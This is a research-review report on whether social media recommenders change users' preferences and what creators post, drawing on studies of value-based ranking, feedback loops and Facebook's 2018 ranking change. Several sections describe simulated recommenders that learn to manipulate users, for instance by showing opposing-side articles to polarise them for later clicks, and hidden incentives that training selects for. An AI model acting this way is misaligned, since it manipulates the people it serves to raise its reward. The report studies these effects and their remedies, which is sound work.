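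Another possibility is to ask people about their values once instead of asking about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026), a language model labelled the posts in people's X feeds using the same 19 values that Epstein and colleagues used. Each user had a positive or negative weight for each value, and the system scored each post by combining its labels with the user's weights. The formula resembles X's own, but it uses values in place of predicted likes and replies, and the user sets the weights.

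Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, 250 people set the weights themselves and watched their feeds change. Participants then saw their new feed beside X's usual one, without labels, and had to say which was which. They could tell the feeds apart, though this became harder as they combined more values.

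The order of posts in the new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. Across 188 of the new feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. A new feed and X's feed would put a random pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time.

So ranking by declared values can produce a very different feed that people recognise as theirs. That doesn't show they are better off with it, and the difficulty with Schwartz's list applies here too, since someone who values kindness may still want to see football. Epstein, who worked on both papers, told Stanford HAI that ranking by personal values could produce feeds that merely echo people's tastes. He and his colleagues suggest also looking for posts that express values shared across political divides, but then someone other than the user would again have to decide what the feed is for.

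Companies may not want these remedies if they reduce traffic. The journalists Roose, Isaac and Frenkel reported in 2020 that Facebook had tried demoting posts that its users considered "bad for the world" and cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

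## Whether recommenders change users' preferences

Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that recommender systems change what people want. He says a system that maximises clicks does better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by just showing them things they already like, because it can then show them things they are likely to click on. He argues that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the system makes people more extreme. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

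If he is right, a short trial of a new objective would miss much of the damage done by the old one.

### Russell's argument and a simpler one

Russell's argument depends on five premises. One is that the system maximises clicks or something like them, which is roughly true of most large platforms. Another is that what people see can change what they want, and hardly anyone denies that this sometimes happens.

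Russell's argument also requires users to click more after the system changes their preferences. Making them more predictable doesn't guarantee this, because someone who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable. His argument therefore depends on people with extreme views reliably clicking on certain things. That is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it in the passage where he makes the claim.

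Training also has to credit a recommendation with the clicks it brings about later. A system that learns only from the response to the current item isn't rewarded for making users more likely to click on future ones. Finally, changing users has to produce enough extra clicks for training to detect, and more than the system loses by not simply serving their existing tastes.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a question posted to an online forum for effective altruists, zdgroff (2021) doubted the last premise. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes, but thought that people are hard to change, so with current algorithms any gain from changing them would be lost in the noise. The replies included anecdotes about people whom Fox News had transformed, but no measurement of a recommender changing what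 anyone wanted.

zdgroff also distinguished preferences from information. If YouTube introduces a man to a gardening channel and he then watches every new video, his clicks have become more predictable, but he may have liked gardening all along. Another user, Ozzie Gooen, thought the line between the two was thin, and asked on which side of it a disagreement about abortion would fall. Clicks can't settle the matter, since they look the same whether the man has acquired a taste or found a channel.

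A user called reallyeli gave a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. This may make them more radical, so they click on more of it, and the cycle continues. In this explanation, the change in users is a side effect, because training would have favoured the same content even if nobody's views had changed.

Both accounts predict the same feed and the same radicalised users, but they imply different remedies. If Russell is right, a platform could remove the system's incentive to change users' preferences by training it only on immediate clicks. That would achieve nothing if reallyeli is right that optimising for immediate clicks causes the harm.

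reallyeli also suggested a way to tell the accounts apart. Give the system a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and another that fewer people click on but that polarises those who do. A system that merely shows people what they click on would choose the more popular item, so a consistent preference for the polarising one would support Russell. reallyeli wasn't sure that any natural example of such an item exists.

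### Why the planning horizon matters

Suppose users click on an ordinary item with probability 0.6. They click on a polarising item with probability 0.4, but seeing it once raises the probability of every later click from 0.6 to 0.8. A myopic recommender, trained to maximise the response to the next item or session, shows the ordinary item because users are more likely to click on it.

A long-horizon recommender adds up expected clicks over time. It usually counts later clicks for less, multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future. The two choices are then worth

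$$V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{0.6}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{polarising}}=0.4+\frac{0.8\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The polarising item gets 0.2 fewer clicks than the ordinary one now and 0.2 more at every later step, so its discounted total is higher whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, for example, it gets 7.6 discounted clicks and the ordinary item gets 6.

Both recommenders have the objective of maximising clicks, but they differ in how far ahead they count them, which is important. Two companies could publish the same list of rewarded actions and still give their systems opposite incentives if one counted only today's actions and the other also counted next month's.

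The threshold for $\gamma$ also depends on how easily people change. If the item affects only those who click on it, as in reallyeli's version, the average gain at each later step falls to 0.08 and $\gamma$ must exceed about 0.71. If it raises everyone's later click probability by only 0.001, $\gamma$ must exceed 0.995, so the system has to give weight to clicks hundreds of steps away. Distinguishing an effect that small from chance takes about two million later recommendations in each group being compared. A large platform makes far more than that in total, but not after each of its millions of items, so the system would have to pool data from similar items. This roughly quantifies zdgroff's objection.

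### Systems that learn to change their users

A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied whether short-sighted training reliably removes the incentive to make users easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system would keep behaving as though the incentive didn't exist, however long it trained.

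They tested this with a small game in which a learner repeatedly cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 from the next. A properly myopic learner should therefore defect every time, even though it would do better in the long run by cooperating. Cooperation is the warning sign because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation, as a recommender would if it showed the polarising item.

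With a simple training method, myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the learners now cooperated, although the reward in each round hadn't changed. Learners that happened to cooperate tended to be in a better position when they were compared, so fewer of them were replaced. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs when set to ignore the future completely.

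Something similar could happen at a company that tests several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one people use most. Even if each version were myopic, the company would be selecting for effects that take weeks to appear.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that showing someone an article always increases that person's interest in the topic, and that people use the service more if they like the top article and less if they don't. Users' interests were therefore bound to change, and the experiment tested only whether population-based training made them change faster. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner than ordinarily trained ones. They also shifted users' interests further, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, they shifted interests less than ordinarily trained ones did.

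After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up almost the entire audience. In a platform's data, a change like this in who uses the platform could be mistaken for a change in users' preferences. Suppose half of 100 users click on 40% of what they see and the other half click on 80%. If 25 of the less keen users leave, the average rises from 60% to 67%, though nobody's tastes have changed.

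Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner would leave a copy before it could benefit from the changes it had made there. That worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at recommenders that plan ahead by design. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a series of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew a diagram of what causes what in such a system. In the intended route, a recommendation affects the user's recorded behaviour, and the record determines the reward. But there is another route:

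$$A_t \rightarrow \theta_{t+1} \rightarrow S_{t+2} \rightarrow R_{t+1}$$

The recommendation $A_t$ changes the user's interests $\theta_{t+1}$, which affect how the user responds to the next recommendation. That response is recorded in $S_{t+2}$ and so affects $R_{t+1}$, the reward for the next recommendation. The term "user tampering" describes cases where a system can collect more reward by changing the user's interests in this way.

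Kasirzadeh and Evans use an example to explain why the diagram must include the user's interests, even though the system never observes them. Two students, Alice and Bob, have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

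The diagram shows only that a system could do better by changing users' interests. To define when a system actually does this, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare its recommendations with those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests. If the two differ in any situation, the system is exploiting its effect on interests. This definition makes precise the question on which Russell and reallyeli disagreed.

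Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation offered each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that every right-wing article made left-wing users more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%, and the reverse for right-wing users. They took this idea from research by Bail and others in which seeing posts from the other side could make people more polarised. Centrist users' chances of clicking on each kind of article stayed the same throughout.

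They trained a Q-learning system on five such users with a discount factor of 0.999. In roughly the first quarter of each session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly recommended articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on. In the second half, it switched to articles from the user's own side and got the extra clicks. With centrists, it mostly recommended what they already liked.

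The system passed the test that reallyeli proposed by choosing items that got fewer clicks at the time but more clicks later. This strategy can increase total clicks. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each right-wing article raises the left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a tenth of its current value. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average, while seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18.

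However, a much cruder policy earned a similar reward in the simulation. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck to whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy although a nearly equally good alternative existed. It also gives some support to zdgroff, since the system gained little from deliberate manipulation even in a tiny world that allowed it. (The random phase would have polarised users a bit as well, so the crude policy wasn't harmless.)

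Russell co-wrote a study that models his claim about predictability more directly, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022). Carroll and colleagues assumed that people gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with what they expect the feed to show them, and that people with certain preferences choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. They say they chose this set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this.

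They then compared a myopic recommender with a long-horizon one. The table gives the total value of what users consumed, judged by their preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Preferences used to judge | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
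| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender did best by the first standard, the only one a company would normally measure. But its users got nothing of value according to the preferences they started with. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction but less, so in this model a short horizon reduces the problem without removing it.

The last column shows the remedy proposed by Carroll and colleagues, who trained the recommender to maximise the sum of all three measures, so that it lost reward for serving people things they would not have valued without its influence. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system. They describe this loss as slight, but a company might well object to it.

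The remedy requires an estimate of users' preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to train the penalised recommender. That recommender scored almost as well as one trained with direct access to the simulated users. But the method relies on an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, and the example of the party guest with the potato chips shows how wrong such assumptions can be.

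Carroll and colleagues call the preference changes that occur with a random feed "natural" and use them to approximate having no recommender, but a random feed also influences users. The penalty could also discourage good changes. Someone who gradually comes to enjoy jazz through his feed may be very glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues accept that a system shouldn't try to keep people's tastes from changing.

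### Feedback loops without planning

In several other models, a recommender changes its users without any planning at all. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, assumed that each click on an item raises the user's interest in it by a fixed step, and that each time the user sees the item without clicking, interest falls by the same step. If $\mu$ is the level of interest and $\delta$ is the size of the step, the average change each time the item appears is

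$$E[\Delta\mu]=\delta\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-\mu}}-1\right)$$

At an interest of 0, the user clicks half the time and interest stays level on average. At an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time, so interest rises by an average of almost half a step per showing. The user then clicks even more often, and interest rises faster. Below 0, the user clicks less than half the time, so interest falls, and it falls faster as clicks become rarer. Users therefore end up strongly liking or disliking whatever they see often enough.

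Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds each, showing a user five items at a time from a pool of 100. The user's interests drifted towards extremes under all five, even the one that chose items at random. Drift was slowest under the random recommender and fastest under one that always picked the items that shifted the user's interests most, which also maximised long-term engagement. In this model, the user's psychology makes the drift inevitable, and the recommender affects only its speed.

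A larger pool of items slowed the drift when the recommender chose at random or spent time trying out new items, because each item appeared less often. A larger pool sped up the drift when the recommender already knew the user's interests, or which items would shift them fastest. As in the earlier model of harmful posts, the effect of volume depends on how the system selects items.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, objected that Jiang and colleagues had treated items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a person's reaction to one video to predict their reaction to similar ones. Three of the four authors worked at Facebook. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common method that describes each user and item with a list of numbers and predicts that a user will like an item if the two lists match well.

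The simulations rest on the assumption that people drift towards what the system predicts they will like and away from what it predicts they will dislike. If the system estimates a 70% chance that someone will like a video, the real chance is about 76%, even for the least impressionable simulated users. The system learns from the user's response and raises its estimate, but the real chance then rises again.

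Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process has no stable end point. Its only equilibrium is a neutral estimate of the user's preferences, and any departure from it grows. This follows almost directly from the assumption, since an estimate that always lags behind the user can never settle.

Kalimeris and colleagues simulated users who were already interested in a rare kind of problematic item. The chance that the system would recommend such items kept rising over time, even when they made up only 0.1% of the items available. The system reached them through ordinary items that resembled them. If real systems behave like this, removing most of the problematic items won't protect the people who are most interested in them.

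Another model, by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assumes what psychologists call biased assimilation. When people see something they like, their preferences move towards it, and when they see something they dislike, their preferences move away. Preferences and items are arrows of equal length, and the user's liking for an item, *a*, is the cosine of the angle between them (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite directions). If the recommender keeps showing one item, then at each step

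$$\frac{1}{a_{\text{new}}^2}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\eta)^2}\left(\frac{1}{a_{\text{old}}^2}-1\right)$$

where $\eta$ measures how impressionable the user is. With $\eta$ at 0.1, someone who starts with a faint liking of 0.1 reaches 0.9 after 32 showings.

A recommender can very easily satisfy highly impressionable users by finding one thing they don't dislike and repeating it until they love it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore set a different goal: recommending things people enjoy while leaving their preferences roughly where they started. They showed that a recommender can do this by mixing items whose effects nearly cancel out, if the catalogue is varied enough. So a recommender's objective can determine whether even highly impressionable users change much.

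These loops all depend on people wanting more of what they have seen and liked. Dean and Morgenstern point out that boredom works the other way, and cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations. Nobody watches the same repair video 32 times and loves it more each time. A realistic user probably does both, perhaps tiring of a particular joke while becoming more attached to the comedian, and the balance between the two could decide whether a feed narrows someone's tastes. (A later section compares how different user models respond to the same feed.)

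### What is known about real platforms

It isn't clear how many real recommenders plan over long horizons. Carroll and colleagues described long-term optimisation as a growing trend in 2022 and mentioned work by YouTube and Meta. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite two Facebook papers, from 2018 and 2020, as evidence that the company had begun using reinforcement learning. One reply to zdgroff said that Facebook had experimented with using it to adjust notifications, but that a myopic method might have worked just as well.

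These papers show that companies were interested, but the papers are several years old, and deciding when to send a notification is a different task from choosing political videos. We also can't infer much about a system's horizon from its use of reinforcement learning. In the earlier example, a system with a discount factor of 0.3 would still choose the ordinary item over the polarising one.

X's formula from August 2026 is more recent evidence, and it points the other way. It scores each post by the user's predicted reactions to it, so the ranking step itself is largely myopic. The predicted chance that the user will follow the author is a partial exception, since a follow affects what the user sees later. But X, like any platform, can still choose its weights by watching what happens to users over weeks or months, and Krueger and colleagues' game suggests that this can reintroduce a longer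 horizon.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence recommenders have on users in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from a 2014 study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which the films recommended and the films watched both became less varied over time. But when Jiang and colleagues tried their own model on the MovieLens data, the answer depended on what they used as a proxy for interest.

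The YouTube studies described earlier count against a large effect on most people, though not against slow changes or changes in a small group.

Facebook ran a large experiment that might look like direct evidence. Kalimeris and colleagues identified users who, in an average week, saw what a classifier judged to be borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos. The site's rules allowed this material. For about 37,000 of these users, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and it left the feeds of a similar number unchanged. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material than the second. The first group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%, whereas Facebook's demotion of posts that were "bad for the world" reduced use.

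The widening gap could mean that the first group was losing interest in these videos or that the second group was becoming more interested. It could also mean that the system was getting fewer clicks on them from the first group and had lowered its estimate of that group's interest, even though the interest itself hadn't changed. The experiment measured what people saw and how they reacted, but never gave the two groups the same choices afterwards.

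zdgroff suggested doing exactly that. One group would use a recommender and another wouldn't, and then both would choose from the same options, to see whether the first had become more predictable. This could detect a change, although, as zdgroff acknowledged, it couldn't separate new preferences from new information. It also couldn't tell Russell's explanation from reallyeli's, since both predict that users will change.

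A company could go further by training one recommender to maximise immediate clicks and another to maximise clicks over several months, and assigning users to them at random. If Russell is right, the second should show people more things that they are less likely to click on now but that make them click more later. The company would need to track everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using the app, so that it didn't mistake bored users leaving for a change in taste.

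## How ranking changes what people post

If ranking changes what people post, it changes the pool for everyone, including the control group in any experiment that compares two recommenders.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking changes what people post. He treats engagement ranking as a selection environment in which some messages are rewarded, people learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes. On his view, ranking could do serious harm even though experiments on readers' beliefs have had mixed results. The paper is a commentary and does not measure how much the supply has changed.

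If Clementson is right, harm that seems to come from content volume may come from the optimisation objective. A researcher who finds that a tenth of a platform's political posts are vicious attacks might conclude that people would post them anyway, even if some were posted only because ranking rewarded earlier attacks.

Ranking can change the mix of people who post, even if nobody learns to write differently. Suppose 900 calm people and 100 angry ones post about politics. If ranking gives the calm ones so few readers that a tenth of those remaining quit each month, while all the angry ones continue, the angry share rises from 10% to 28% in a year. Asking posters whether they had become angrier would not reveal this shift.

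### A platform that learns too slowly

Posters also respond to how quickly a platform rewards good work. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, modelled this as a game in which *N* producers compete for recommendations over *T* rounds. In each round one user arrives, and the platform picks a producer for that user on the basis of past work, before it sees the new work. In the simplest version, each producer chooses a number *p* every round, which is both the effort they make and the quality of the result. The effort costs $p^c$ whether or not the platform picks them, and a recommendation is worth 1. Producer *j* tries to maximise

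$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta^t\left(r_j^t-(p_j^t)^c\right)\right]$$

where $r_j^t$ is 1 if the platform recommends the producer in round *t* and 0 if not, and $\beta$, which is below 1, makes later rounds count for less.

The platform uses Hedge, a standard learning rule that recommends producer *j* with probability

$$(1-\gamma)\frac{e^{\eta_t Q_j^t}}{\sum_k e^{\eta_t Q_k^t}}+\frac{\gamma}{N}$$

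Here $Q_j^t$ is the total quality of the producer's past work, and $\gamma$ is the share of recommendations that the platform makes at random. The learning rate, $\eta_t$, determines how strongly past quality affects the choice, and it typically shrinks over time in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Now suppose a producer considers making no effort in one round. This saves $p^c$ immediately. It also reduces the chance of a recommendation in each later round, but by no more than $(1-\gamma)\eta p$. Adding up those losses over a long future, with later ones counting for less, gives at most $(1-\gamma)\eta p\beta/(1-\beta)$. The effort is worth making only if the saving is no larger than this, so

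$$p^{\,c-1}\le(1-\gamma)\,\eta\,\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

The most effort a producer will make shrinks with the learning rate. If $\beta$ is 0.9, *c* is 2, $\eta_t$ is $1/\sqrt{t}$ and the platform makes hardly any random recommendations, the limit is about 0.9 in round 100 and 0.09 in round 10,000. By then one excellent video barely improves a producer's chances of being recommended, so it isn't worth the effort.

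The platform in this model tries to maximise what users get out of the content, not engagement. Even a company with an ideal objective could therefore end up with careless work because its system learned too slowly, not because of the objective or the audience's taste.

Raising the learning rate is the obvious remedy, but the competition may then have no stable outcome of the simplest kind. Hu and colleagues propose a threshold instead: the platform permanently stops recommending anyone whose work falls below it. They set the threshold just under

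$$q=\left(\frac{\beta}{N}\right)^{1/c}$$

because each of *N* equal producers has a 1/*N* chance of the next recommendation, which is worth $\beta/N$ today. A higher threshold would cost more to meet than staying in the game is worth. With the same figures as before, ten producers would keep their effort at about 0.3 in every round except the last, when they have nothing left to lose. A thousand producers would manage only 0.03, since each has so little chance of a recommendation. A larger pool thus weakens everyone's incentive to do good work. Another of Hu and colleagues' rules avoids this by giving each producer a separate standard and a separate group of users, so that fewer of them compete for the same people.

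Hu and colleagues don't expect companies to use these exact algorithms. The thresholds require the platform to know the quality of everything, including work it didn't recommend, but real companies mostly have clicks and likes. One misjudged video could end a good producer's career. A platform that can assess a new post before recommending it could reward effort at once, which the model rules out.

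Careless work may be harmless, but *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) is closer to the harms at issue because it models creators who can invest in quality or in tricks that raise engagement. Ranking by engagement encourages both, and can leave users worse off than random recommendations would. Making the tricks harder can lower the average quality of what users consume, perhaps because creators who annoy people with clickbait have to offer something good to keep them.

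A ranking can also get worse even when its criteria stay the same. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who repeatedly rewrote documents to rank higher with a language model that used fixed criteria. Over 20 rounds, the features that ranked well became a poorer guide to quality, as rated by independent judges.

### When users and creators change together

*User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) models how users and creators influence each other. It represents each user's tastes as an arrow that moves as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Each creator also has an arrow, which moves towards the tastes of users who like the creator's work and away from the tastes of those who don't.

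Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has some chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too fast, then from almost any starting point everyone ends up in a single group or in two groups with opposite tastes. This suggests that mixing random or more varied content into narrow feeds, a common remedy, could make what people post less varied. Suppose a platform shows a cook's videos only to people who love cooking, and a chess player's only to people who love chess. Both creators have good reason to keep making the same kind of videos. If the platform shows both to everybody, they face the same audience and drift towards whatever it likes on average.

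In one set of simulations with 50 creators and 100 users, Lin and colleagues showed each user only the creators closest to their tastes. The polarisation score in the table is 1 when all creators are identical or opposite, and about 0.27 when they point in random directions.

| Creators available to each user | Polarisation after 1,000 steps | Variety in each user's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
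| 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

Narrow feeds kept the pool varied, but each user saw almost none of that variety. When all 50 creators were available, the pool split into two camps, and users saw some variety only because about 12% of their recommendations came from the opposite camp.

The theorem gives no timescale for the split, and it happened less in simulations where some of the users' tastes never changed. Real creators can also ignore people outside their audience, as a cook with loyal fans presumably would if chess players disliked her videos. So the model is weak evidence that varied feeds polarise real platforms, though it shows how a remedy's long-term effect could be the opposite of its immediate one.

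### Rewards for outrage

Munger, who co-wrote *Right-Wing YouTube*, believes that audience feedback to producers is by far the largest effect of social media, and that experiments on individual users miss it. William Brady and his colleagues found some support for this in 2021, reporting that Twitter users expressed more outrage after others had rewarded it.

That finding shows that posters learn from feedback, but readers would give some likes and shares under any ranking. Suppose 4% of readers like a calm post and 5% like an angry one. If each post gets 10,000 views, the calm one gets 400 likes and the angry one 500, a difference the writer might not notice. If ranking gives the angry post 30,000 views, it gets 1,500 likes. The writer sees only these totals, in which ranking has turned a small difference in demand into a large difference in reward.

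People can also pick up outrage by imitation, which would explain why users who saw fewer toxic posts in the browser-extension experiment also wrote fewer. Posters also respond to what they believe about ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which some creators thought that algorithms favoured provocative content and adjusted their work to match. If creators act on such beliefs, a company that stopped rewarding provocation might see little change until they noticed.

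Some creators adapt to ranking only up to a point. The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* describes how its writer learned video editing, bought microphones and tried meme carousels to rank higher on Instagram, but still refuses to use clickbait headlines. A carefully edited video about a congressional hearing got 788 views. If writers like this one stop posting, the pool of content gets worse even though none of them lowered their standards.

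### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe the point system behind the change. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. These points were then multiplied according to how closely people were connected.

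That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. A post about things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone would have carried the same weight as 480,000 likes, before multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also had a commercial reason to object, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

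Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted the party's posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents but ended up using them because they got the most engagement.

These people knew why they had changed their posts, which makes their accounts valuable. But the 80% is one team's estimate, and a party that has turned nasty may prefer to blame Facebook. A Washington Post article, republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), compared the complaints with an outside analysis of Polish parties' official pages by Dominik Batorski, who founded a social media analytics firm. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get a high number of shares, as the complaints would suggest. However, the opposition Civic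 Platform appeared to have turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. (Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.)

There is decent evidence that the rewards changed, but the evidence that the big Polish parties changed their own posts is mixed. New parties may have mattered more. The far-right Confederation, formed in late 2018, gained the largest Facebook following of any Polish party. The head of its social media team called the ranking a "hate algorithm", said the party was good at emotional messages, and credited Facebook with 70% of its rise.

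Facebook gradually cut the weight of an angry reaction from 5 to 0 by October 2020. A year later the Confederation hadn't noticed much difference. Comments and reshares may still have boosted its posts, or its supporters may have wanted the posts enough to keep them popular.

The newer evidence is mostly about what people see rather than what they post. Brady led an experiment on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, with 2,000 partisans and three different feeds. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed amplified outrage, but its account doesn't cover whether participants then posted more outrage themselves.

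### Ranking or audience demand

Newspapers ran lurid crime stories, and television producers booked guests who would shout at each other, long before platforms ranked feeds. A Facebook spokesman made a similar argument in 2021, saying that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed.

The reply shows that engagement ranking isn't necessary for outrage to be rewarded. But it supports the explanation from volume and choice less than it seems to, because newspapers and broadcasters also had objectives, such as sales and ratings. Editors could also reject a story that would sell. And a long-standing problem can still get worse, as Facebook's own researchers thought this one had.

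To separate the effects of ranking from those of demand, researchers need cases where one changes and the other doesn't. A study of local US parties from 2016 to 2021 came close. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, engagement with Republican pages rose significantly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. If Republican voters had just become keener, engagement would probably have risen on both. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they couldn't identify the cause without access to the algorithm. The study also measured reactions to the parties' posts, not whether the posts themselves changed, which is the question here. Comparing what the same party wrote on each site would help, unless it published the same text on both.

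A platform could get a clearer answer by randomising the people who post instead of the people who read. For several months, it could give angry posts by half of its political accounts the same reach as calm ones, and leave the other half under the usual ranking. Readers' tastes would be the same for both halves, so if the first half wrote fewer angry posts than the second, ranking would be responsible. If both halves wrote as many angry posts as each other, the anger would more likely come from demand or from the writers' own convictions. The experiment might underestimate the effect of ranking, because accounts in the first half would still see others' angry posts succeed and might copy them.

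Researchers could study a recent change at X in a similar way. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, and that X had increased the weight of predicted replies for friends' posts the month before. He claimed that ragebait had fallen by about an order of magnitude, though Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported no such improvement. If Bier is right, accounts that relied on angry replies from strangers should have lost much of their reach. Researchers could check whether those accounts then changed what they posted on X, and whether they made the same change on other sites, where the ranking had not changed.

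## How the assumed model of the user changes the answer

A recommender's effect depends on who is using it. Researchers who can't observe real people's choices need a user model, which is a set of assumptions about how people react to recommendations. The same recommender can look harmless under one user model and dangerous under another.

Suppose a feed shows 20 items, 3 of them extreme, and the user picks one. Ordinary items have a weight of 1, extreme items have a weight of *w*, and the chance of picking an item is proportional to its weight. The chance of picking an extreme item is then

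$$\frac{3w}{17+3w}$$

The table applies this to four invented users. The last column shows how often each would pick an extreme item without a recommender, if they chose in the same way from the whole catalogue, where 5% of items are extreme.

| User | Weight of extreme items | Extreme picks from the feed | Extreme picks from the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random: picks without looking | 1 | 15% | 5% |
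| Steady: dislikes extreme items | 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Impulsive: acts on impulse half the time | 3 on impulse, otherwise 0.1 | 18% | 7% |
| Changing: dislike turns into liking | 0.1, doubling five times to 3.2 | 36% | 14% |

The feed is the same in every row, but the share of extreme items among people's picks ranges from under 2% to 36%. A researcher would see little to worry about if they assumed the steady user, but a serious problem if they assumed the changing user.

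The comparison with the catalogue varies much less. All four users pick extreme items between 2.5 and 3.3 times as often from the feed as from the catalogue, because the share of extreme items is three times as high in the feed.

For the changing user, however, that ratio depends on why the weight doubled. The ratio in the table is for a weight that would have doubled anyway, perhaps because of new friends. If the feed caused the change, the weight would have stayed at 0.1 without it, so the right comparison is with the steady user's 0.5%, and the feed has made extreme picks about 70 times as common.

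### Accounts that follow every recommendation

An audit account is an automated account that researchers run to record what a recommender shows it. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each account watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right, for 30 seconds each. The researchers recorded the account's YouTube homepage, then started it on a random video from those it had watched. From there it watched whichever video YouTube queued next, for 20 steps, like a person who had left autoplay on.

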